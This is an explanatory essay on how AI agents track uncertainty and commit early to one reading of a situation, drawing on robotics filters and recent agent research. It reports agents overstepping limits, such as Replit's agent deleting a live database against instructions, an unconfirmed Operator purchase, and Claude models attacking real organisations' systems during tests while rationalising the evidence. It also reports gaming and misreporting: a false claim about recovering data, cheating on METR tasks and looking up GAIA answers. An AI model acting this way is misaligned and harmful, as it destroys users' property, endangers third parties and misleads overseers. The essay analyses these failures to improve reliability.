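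Only a mistaken view of the situation is clearly a state estimation problem, which is what probabilistic robotics set out to solve. A misunderstood goal can also be treated as one if the state includes what the user wants. An agent unsure whether "clean up the database" meant deleting records could then ask. But an agent that deletes a database it knows is live and knows it must not touch has no mistaken belief to correct.

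The best-known case is hard to classify. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* recounts how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being explicitly told not to make changes. The agent then gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered. Other incidents are similarly ambiguous.

| Incident | Apparent cause | Other explanations that would fit |
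|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database (2025) | Instruction overridden | It took the data for a disposable copy, or it made a slip that a second run would not repeat |
| OpenAI's Operator agent makes a purchase without the user's confirmation (2025) | Instruction overridden | It took an earlier message for consent, or it skipped a step it usually takes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on METR's tasks (2026) | Goal overridden | It misunderstood which solutions were allowed |
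| Agents look up GAIA answers online (2026) | Goal overridden | They treated the answer page as one more source, since the task called for web research |

Erratic slips are the easiest of the three to demonstrate in a laboratory and the hardest to identify in public incidents. The Princeton runs contain many tasks that an agent completed four times and failed once. A public incident happens once, and usually nobody restores the system to its earlier state and reruns the agent a hundred times. Without those reruns, a slip looks the same as a stable tendency to ignore an instruction.

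Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have given early warning of the Replit and Operator failures. For Replit, they cite tests of how severe an agent's errors are and whether it still obeys a reworded prohibition. For Operator, they cite tests for rule compliance and unusual sequences of actions. They make this argument in hindsight, and the tests would have flagged a risk but not its cause.

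Public incidents don't give a failure rate either, because nobody publishes how many sessions ended without trouble. A failure that destroys data once in 100,000 sessions would probably not appear in a benchmark with 825 runs, but it could happen every week in a product with millions of users.

To tell whether an agent misunderstood the situation or disregarded an instruction, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read before it acted. If a tool had just returned a message identifying the database as live, the agent is less likely to have been unaware of that, although it may have misread the message. The agent's own account is weaker evidence, as the false answer about Replit's data suggests.

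## Do AI agents commit too early to one reading of a situation?

An AI agent's memory is mostly text. The software around the language model records the instructions, the tool results and everything the model has written, and passes this record back to the model at every step. If the model writes down a guess as fact and later steps build on it, the agent could repeat the older robots' mistake.

### How a guess enters the record

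A language model produces text one fragment at a time:

1. The model reads the record and computes a probability for every possible next word fragment.
2. The software picks one fragment, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.
3. The software adds that fragment to the record, without the probabilities.
4. The model reads the longer record and computes new probabilities.

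Suppose a customer with two flights on Tuesday writes "cancel my Tuesday flight". When the model starts to write which flight the customer means, it gives "morning" a probability of 60% and "evening" 40%. The software picks "morning", and the record now contains a statement that the customer wants to cancel the morning flight, with no indication of how close the choice was.

A Bayes filter would not change its probabilities after this statement, because the agent's own guess is not an observation of what the customer wants. A language model may count the statement as evidence, since it learned from text in which flat statements are usually true. If it treats the statement as 90% reliable, the probability of the morning flight rises from 60% to 93% without any new evidence. The robot in the Tiger problem made a similar mistake when it counted one echo as several independent sounds.

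The model could also have written that the customer might mean either flight, and asked which one. Text can describe several possibilities at once, so nothing in the design forces an agent to commit early to one of them. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents do.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe the usual agent as a rule that turns a text history into actions, with no explicit belief about the hidden state. Such an agent can act differently on two histories that support the same probabilities because their wording differs. They list premature commitment among the results, though they are also proposing a separate belief module as the solution.

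When the record of a long task outgrows what the model can read, many agents replace the older part with a summary. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-BRACE* that a plain summary reduces the belief to a point estimate. If the summary in the flight example mentions only the morning flight, the agent loses both the alternative and the customer's ambiguous message.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

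The best-known evidence of early commitment comes from conversations in which the user reveals a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

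Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each version of each task ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. Models that received all the pieces together as a bullet list kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did not itself cause the drop.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of each model's scores across repeated runs of the same instruction. The 90th percentile was only 16% lower than before, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. A gap of about 30 points remained even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user.

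For two models, Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's earlier messages, on four of the six tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a bullet list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, then restated in full at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| In pieces, each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

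The final restatement and the bullet list each gave GPT-4o the same information in one message, but the model scored 14 points lower with the restatement. The difference must come from the conversation before the restatement.

Laban and colleagues identify four causes of the drop: the models answered too soon and filled gaps with assumptions, relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote overlong replies. Only the first two are clearly early commitment. The test was also artificial, since nobody told the models that more information was coming. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability. That is compatible with early commitment, because a model can only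 settle on the wrong interpretation if the request allows more than one.

### What happens when the model's own replies disappear

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Performance still dropped when the instruction came in pieces, and it was clearly worse in 977 of 2,989 comparisons. The size of the drop varied widely with the model and the task, and models that did better on complete instructions did not always have a smaller drop.

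Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the loss. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If early guesses had caused most of the loss, deleting them should have recovered most of it, but scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. This average may understate the harm from early replies, because the deletion also removed useful work, but it suggests that they explain only a small part of the loss.

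The harm was concentrated in particular replies. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model redo everything after it. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of that improvement is probably luck, since each conversation had gone badly to begin with and got about six new attempts. In a check on one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still helped more than rerunning the conversation.

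Other recent results also suggest that this weakness varies between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model could search documents. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to recover 92% to 100% of the performance they show when given complete instructions, so the weakness is not inherent in language models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models use old evidence as a conversation gets longer. GPT-5 kept 94% of the answers it had initially got right, while the open models were less stable.

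### Models that read their own mistakes

An early error can also make later errors more likely, even when the task is unambiguous. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

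To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone did not explain their mistakes. They still made more mistakes after reading wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

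A likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the style of what came before, so it is likely to add more mistakes to a record that is full of them. The older robots did not have this problem, because a wrong position in memory made a robot misinterpret its sensor readings but did not make its wheels slip more.

The reasoning versions of Qwen3, however, which write out intermediate steps before answering, stayed just as accurate even when every past answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. Either may have protected them. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning in its original form may matter less than it did in 2025.

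Reasoning did not help in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, where two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two results are compatible, because reasoning lets a model recompute a sum that the record fully specifies, but it can't supply a fact that the user hasn't yet mentioned.

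Most agents' work is also very different from arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's notes on failed agent runs for signs of repeated mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These figures are rough because judging whether a step was wrong in such tasks is subjective.

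### Belief inertia

An agent can also overlook a clear observation. In one ALFWorld example, the latest observation lists a knife on the table, but the agent then reasons that it still needs to find one. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such cases in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and measured what the model would have answered about the overlooked fact at three moments.

At each moment, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the record, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word. They then subtracted the model's general leaning towards either answer, which they measured by asking the same question without any history. The result is a log-odds score that is positive if the model favours the true answer and negative if it favours the false one.

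Before the agent acted, the score was close to zero. After the action, but before the result arrived, it became strongly negative, which means the model already assigned a higher probability to a wrong outcome. The observation then raised the score slightly, but not above zero. For example, a score of −2 gives the truth a 12% probability, and a rise to −1 increases it only to 27%, even though the observation explicitly contains the fact. In terms of the Bayes filter, the prediction was too confident and the correction too weak. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

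They then added a description of the true situation to the record. The scores became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, which suggests that the wrong belief had made them fail more often. But the description may have given the agents more information than the observation they overlooked. And because Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, the probes can't show how common the problem is. The agents they trained in their main experiments were also small (1.7 and 3 billion parameters), so belief inertia may be weaker in the largest models.

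### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

The most serious known cases involve much stronger models. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable.

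| Model | Its reading of the situation | What reliably stopped it when Anthropic replayed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | A flat statement that the target was real |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | A line in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | A firm notice that access was prohibited |
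| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | No replays |

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it considered that explanation too generous and named two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, which it called biased reasoning, and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it called recklessness.

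The evidence of bias is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the instructions had ruled out internet access and the separate copies did not see those instructions. But the model also treated signs that the systems were real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so once a model adopts that explanation, hardly any evidence can count against it.

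A cautious agent could still have stopped, because being wrong about the simulation would harm real people. Minerva's 1% rule dealt with the same kind of risk. But a stated probability offers little protection if the agent changes it to fit its plan. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most and defended its next step. Across similar exchanges, it fell back on certainty that it was in a simulation 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

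A wrong belief also doesn't fully explain the actions. At one decision point, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. If the belief had caused the actions, correcting it should have reduced them.

Anthropic suspects that momentum contributed. When it added a reminder of the permitted targets right before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the action, the model stopped in only 40%, even though the reminder was still in the record.

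Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In later simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Anthropic was investigating its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

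### Why an agent can still change course

A robot that stored only one position had deleted the sensor readings that could have corrected it, but an agent that keeps its full record can go back to the original information. Suppose an agent books an evening flight in response to an ambiguous request. If the customer later mentions looking forward to the morning flight, the agent can reread the request, see that it was ambiguous and change the booking.

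Late in its run, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped attacking it. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If every ten steps gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 steps about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

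Agents also usually fail to recover from mistakes in ordinary work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong. Hard tasks, which produce many errors close together, may explain some of this association, but it is also consistent with agents building on their mistakes.

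Feedback made a large difference. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because their tools returned results that exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. An agent that keeps the evidence can recover, but it often needs a new and unmistakable signal before it uses that evidence.

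Some early commitments come from misjudging the consequences of actions rather than from hidden facts. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested models in settings where nothing was random and found that they still made short-sighted early choices and rarely recovered. Looking several moves ahead helped considerably, but a better belief about the present state would not have helped.

### Beliefs inside the network

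An agent may also have more information to work with than its text record shows. A model computes thousands of internal numbers for each fragment of text it reads, and later steps can use those numbers as well as the words. The network might therefore still hold other readings of a situation even when the text mentions only one.

Adam Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen in small networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, only to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by simple processes with hidden states. Because they knew the processes, they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after every symbol. They found that a linear formula could recover those beliefs from the network's internal activity. In the corridor example, this would be like finding the probabilities of all ten stretches inside a network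 trained only to predict "door" or "no door".

Nobody can calculate the correct belief for a large model working on an open-ended task, so the evidence there is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things and that the result is only suggestive. If it is right, the network represented some doubt that never appeared in the text and did not stop the actions. Wang and colleagues' probes show that the text can also contain the right fact while the network represents the wrong belief.

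### Possibilities nobody listed

A robot's designer could list every place the robot might be, but an agent's designer may not know in advance which question the agent should track. Tracking the probability that its surroundings were real would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which described the company as real in 89% of its answers. Its error was about permission, since it also claimed in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the company was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

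Singh and colleagues specify in advance the kinds of fact their agent should track, such as its location and what it is carrying. They leave to future work how to discover these categories automatically in fully open-ended settings. A person can add "permission" to the list after an incident, but the next failure may depend on a kind of fact that is still missing from it.

### Which robot an agent resembles

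An agent that works from a one-sided summary is much like a robot that stored a single position, because both have lost the evidence for the alternatives. An agent with its full record is closer to Rhino. Rhino's program never deleted the true position but could be slow to return to it, because its filter discarded the readings that contradicted its current estimate. Mythos 5 and the agents with belief inertia also had the contradicting evidence but gave it too little weight.

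The comparison fails when an agent doesn't act on its beliefs. Rhino would have driven correctly once it knew where it was. Anthropic's internal research model behaved similarly in replays: it stopped every time its reasoning began with the statement that the target was real. Opus 4.7 already had that fact right, and Mythos 5 often went ahead even after acknowledging that the target might be real. A better record of uncertainty about whether the internet was real would therefore probably have helped the research model more than the other two.

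## Does an explicit record of uncertainty make AI agents more reliable?

Researchers have tried three main ways of giving AI agents explicit uncertainty. A separate program can run a Bayes filter and pass its probabilities to the language model. The model can write down its beliefs and rate its certainty in each. Software can also use the model's confidence to decide when the agent should stop and ask a person.

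| Method | What goes in | What the software computes | What the agent does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside filter | A model of the world, each action and each observation | A probability for every listed state | Chooses an action from the probabilities, without seeing the history |
| Beliefs in words | The goal, the previous beliefs and the latest observation | An updated list of claims, each with a certainty label | Chooses an action from the list and the latest observation |
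| Asking for help | The model's confidence in each possible next action, and a set of solved examples | The set of actions that pass a confidence threshold | Acts if exactly one action passes, and otherwise asks a person |

### A Bayes filter outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder placed a filter, the Belief-State Engine, between the environment and the language model. After each action, the filter updates its probabilities and the software writes them into a fresh prompt. The model never sees the earlier actions and observations. Two histories that support the same probabilities therefore produce the same prompt, even if their wording differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent then fits the standard theory of POMDPs. The proof doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the model can still choose badly from correct probabilities.

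They tested the filter on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each episode started with one free sound and ended when the agent opened a door.

| What GPT-4o received | Episodes with the right door | Average number of extra listens |
|---|---|---|
| The latest sound only | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| A belief that it maintained in prose | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the filter | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |

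Without the filter, GPT-4o opened a door immediately in every episode, which finds the right door 85% of the time on average. With the filter, it usually listened again first. The best policy in the earlier Tiger calculation was to always wait for a lead of two sounds, which would find the right door 97% of the time and take about 1.7 extra listens. GPT-4o with the filter came close to that policy.

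The samples are small, though. In a standard test that treats the episodes as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same setup again, the agent with the filter won only 21 of 25 episodes, or 84%, which is no better than opening a door immediately. If GPT-4o had always waited for a lead of two, it would have failed four or more of 25 episodes less than 1% of the time, so it probably opened some doors too early, even though the probabilities in its prompt were correct.

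The model did respond to those probabilities. In another test, Chattopadhayay and Halder removed the filter's correction step, so the belief stayed at 50% whatever the sound. GPT-4o then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

The comparison with prose is of limited use because the prose beliefs scored exactly what a constant 50% would have scored. Either GPT-4o wrote no probabilities or the scoring software could not read them. Asking for a written belief was therefore not enough, but a well-kept prose belief might have done better.

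On a larger task, the filter made no clear difference. The agent had to find weak points in a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, giving 64 possible states. The average return was −5.4 with only the latest observation, −2.8 with the filter and +7.9 with the prose belief, but each average had a 95% confidence interval about 25 points wide. A second run with the filter averaged +6.1. The simulation was also unfinished. Its machines never changed state, so the filter's prediction step had no effect.

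The most useful comparisons are missing. The paper's abstract describes six rival methods, but the budget covered only two of them. Chattopadhayay and Halder did not run an ordinary agent that keeps its full history, which could have counted the sounds. They also did not run a conventional planner with the same filter and no language model. On the Tiger problem, such a planner would need only a counter to reach 97%.

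The experiment also gave the filter a correct model of the world, including how often each sound misleads. Few real tasks come with one. To track what a customer wants, a filter would need the probability of every possible message given every possible wish. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the filter's model is wrong. Their results suggest that a language model can use good probabilities, but getting them is harder.

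### Filters that use a language model's judgement

A language model might supply the missing probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, treats the model as a sensor for a filter that tracks the state of the stock market. The model reads the evidence and assigns a probability to each of four states, from "risk-on", when investors readily take risks, to "crisis". The filter then multiplies its own prediction by the model's probability raised to a power:

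new belief ∝ prediction × (model's probability)^η

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. The setting η, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the model's judgement gets. Suppose a similar filter predicts a 90% probability that a customer wants a refund and a 10% probability that they want an exchange. After the customer sends a message, the language model assigns 20% to the refund and 80% to the exchange. The new probability of a refund is 69% if η is 1, 82% if η is 0.5, and still 90% if η is 0.

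This formula can count the same information twice. A Bayes filter needs the probability of the message given each wish, but the model supplies the probability of each wish given the message. Suppose the message contains no information, and the model gives a 90% probability that the customer wants a refund only because most customers do. With η at 1, the filter raises its belief from 90% to 98.8%, and raises it further with every empty message. A lower η slows this down but doesn't stop it. Dixon does not assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, and recommends checking them against actual outcomes. The case study converts the filtered beliefs into stock-market positions, but it doesn't compare them with unfiltered judgements, so the filter's benefit is unknown.

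A language model can also suggest possibilities that the filter's designer left out. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) describes a robot planner that uses a particle filter to track where objects might be. When an observation contradicts some of the samples, the planner deletes them and gives their weight to new hypotheses from a language model. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% probability to a cup being in the cupboard, 30% to the drawer and 20% to the dishwasher, and the robot then finds the cupboard empty. An ordinary filter would raise the drawer to 60% and the dishwasher to 40%. Tru-POMDP leaves them at 30% and 20% and gives the other 50% to the language model's suggestions, which might include the sink.

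This resembles how robot programmers corrected a particle filter that had lost track of the robot, by adding samples that fit the latest reading. It can add a state missing from the filter's list, but only if the model generates that state and the observation clearly contradicts the old possibilities. In the Claude models' cybersecurity tests, a filter that listed only "simulation" might never have added another possibility, because an elaborate enough simulation could explain anything the models observed.

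### Beliefs in words

Other researchers let the language model do the updating itself. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an agent that predicts future events must accompany every tool call with its current probability, notes on the evidence and a reason for any change. The paper says this is not Bayesian inference in any technical sense, because nothing forces the model to follow the rules of probability. The method's advantage is that nobody has to list the states or supply a table of probabilities.

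Singh and colleagues trained small models to keep such a record. Their system, Agent-BRACE, uses two copies of a language model. The first maintains a list of short claims about the world, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second reads the goal, this list and the latest observation, and chooses the next action. Training rewards both copies for completing the task. It also rewards the first for claims that match the true state of the game, for updates that follow logically from the observation, and for using a range of labels.

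Singh and colleagues tested the models on three text games in which the agent explores rooms, finds objects or cooks. They trained the models on only one game, Quest, and allowed up to 100 steps per game in testing.

| Version | Average success, Qwen2.5-3B | Average success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained to act on its full history, with no belief | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE with seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |
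| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, with the belief model frozen | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, with the belief model frozen | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Compared with the agent that used its full history, Agent-BRACE cut the failure rate by about a third with the smaller model and a fifth with the larger one. But the larger model did worse in the cooking game, where it succeeded 69.0% of the time with Agent-BRACE and 75.5% with its full history. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the agent without a belief.

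The clearest evidence for graded uncertainty is that the version with two labels scored 4.5 points lower with one model and 14 points lower with the other. The plain summary did much worse, but Singh and colleagues also left the model that wrote it untrained, so most of that gap may come from the training. The fairer comparison is between the two frozen versions, where labelled claims beat a plain summary by 11 or 12 points, although part of this could come from writing separate claims instead of continuous prose.

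The labels did not work well as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted each label to a probability and calculated the Brier score, which is lower for better predictions. It fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, although they describe their result as better than chance. The conversion may be partly to blame. It counts "unknown" as a probability of about zero, so the score heavily penalises an agent for labelling something "unknown" if it turns out to be true. The labels may still have helped by separating what the agent had seen from what it was guessing.

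### How much of the gain comes from probabilities?

An agent can also keep a compact belief without probabilities. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record its current stage of the task, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions available to it and a few observations worth keeping. At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation and whether the task has progressed. They say explicitly that this record is not a probabilistic estimate.

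Their agent completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier agent trained on the same example runs. Some of this improvement came from a newer base model. But when the method used the same base model as another earlier agent, it still reached 78.2%, compared with that agent's 60.8%. These gains are as large as Agent-BRACE's, although the tasks were different.

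Jiang and colleagues then separated the effects of the record and the training, using a small model on ALFWorld. With the full history and ordinary training, the agent succeeded 48.5% of the time. Training only on actions that had advanced the task raised this to 80.5%, and replacing unhelpful actions in the training examples with the next helpful one raised it to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to the compact belief raised it to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read. Better training examples therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the form of the record for the remaining 5.5 points.

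Singh and colleagues ran PABU on their own games, where it did worse than Agent-BRACE. With Qwen3-4B, PABU reached 82.2% on Quest and 32.5% on cooking, compared with 88.0% and 69.0% for Agent-BRACE. This might mean that certainty labels carry over to new games better than stages of progress do. But the training also differs, since PABU learns from a fixed set of successful runs and Agent-BRACE learns by playing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a fixed set may leave PABU less able to adapt to rare failures.

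Neither paper reports how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. The agents still failed about 10% to 30% of the time in most of these tests, so we can learn little from the results about failures that happen once in a thousand tasks.

### Asking for help

An agent that can recognise when to ask for help doesn't have to resolve its uncertainty alone. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues describe KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one to use.

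KnowNo has a language model propose four next actions, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability the model gives each letter. Using a single letter for each action avoids the problem that the same action can be worded in many ways.

The software could ask for help whenever the top probability is below, say, 90%, but that threshold would be arbitrary if the model is badly calibrated. KnowNo sets the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that learns from solved examples how much confidence the model tends to give the right answer. The procedure for a 10% error target works like this:

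1. Collect 99 example situations and have a person mark the correct action in each.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct action. A high score means the model gave the correct action little confidence.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n examples and an error target ε, take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose probability is at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

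Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The software then keeps every action with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 30%, the software keeps both and the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 8%, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The method works because the new situation is one more draw from the same source as the 99 examples. When all 100 scores are sorted, the new score is equally likely to fall in any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct action passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poorly calibrated model leaves more actions in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues observed this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. It still met the target, but it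 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. This makes the error target apply to the whole task. If the robot instead allowed a 10% error rate at each of five steps, it could fail 41% of the time.

| Robot task | Target success | Correct plans without help | Correct plans with KnowNo | Tasks completed with KnowNo | How often KnowNo asked |
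|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | In 92% of trials |
| Moving objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |

The robot met its targets for correct plans, but in the sorting task it asked people at least one question in nearly every trial. A robot that always asked would make even fewer mistakes, so KnowNo should be judged by how much help it needs to reach a given success rate. A simpler method adds up the probabilities of the most likely actions until they reach a fixed total. To produce plans as good as KnowNo's, it needed help in every sorting trial and in 81% of the kitchen trials.

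The last two columns of success figures also differ, because a robot can choose the right action and then drop the object. The guarantee covers only the choice, and it assumes that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the person answers correctly.

### Why the guarantee is weak for rare failures

A 10% target is far too loose for an agent that moves money or deletes files. For a 0.1% target, the rule for setting the threshold needs at least 999 examples. With fewer, it calls for a score beyond the end of the list, so the software has to keep every action and ask every time. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score on the list, so one strange example can determine it. If the model gave the correct action a probability of only 0.2% in one example, the software would have to keep every action with at least that probability, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

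Even with 999 examples, the 0.1% error rate is only an average across possible sets of examples, and the rate for a particular set may be higher or lower. With 99 examples and a 10% target, the true error rate will usually be between 5% and 16%. Ren and colleagues deal with this by using 400 examples and a stricter setting, which makes them 99% confident of meeting their target. To be 95% confident of a 0.1% error rate, a developer would need about 3,000 examples, the same number that the rule of three requires for direct testing. Conformal prediction can turn poor confidence scores into a usable rule for when to ask, but it still requires a great deal of evidence about rare failures.

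The error rate is also an average over situations. Suppose 1% of instructions could start a fire if the robot misunderstands them. The robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 10% target. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that KnowNo's guarantee is this kind of average. The guarantee also assumes that new cases are *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that every order of the examples and new cases is equally likely. This condition no longer holds when an agent moves to a new office or its users change how they word their requests.

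Rare failures often come from situations that nobody sampled. Claude models attacked real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A thousand correctly configured tests would have included no real targets, so a threshold based on them would have offered no protection.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* gives the language model a library of worked examples that show how to reason about ambiguous instructions, so that it is uncertain only when the instruction is ambiguous. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model so that more often only one action passes the threshold, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. Fewer questions make a robot more practical, but the guarantee still depends on the calibration examples. A developer would need to recalibrate the threshold on fresh examples after the training.

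### Training models to state their confidence

Most agents have no conformal threshold and depend on the model to mention any doubts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models do this without being asked, and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carries some information, but not much. These figures imply that if a supervisor checked every hedged answer, about 17% of the total, the error rate among the unchecked answers would still be about 40%, compared with about 44% for all answers.

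The models also tended to leave their assumptions unstated. When a question didn't specify what it referred to, they sometimes asked for clarification. But when they answered instead, only 27 of their 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. More than half of the 471 were wrong. An agent makes the same kind of early commitment when it chooses between two Tuesday flights without telling the customer that there were two.

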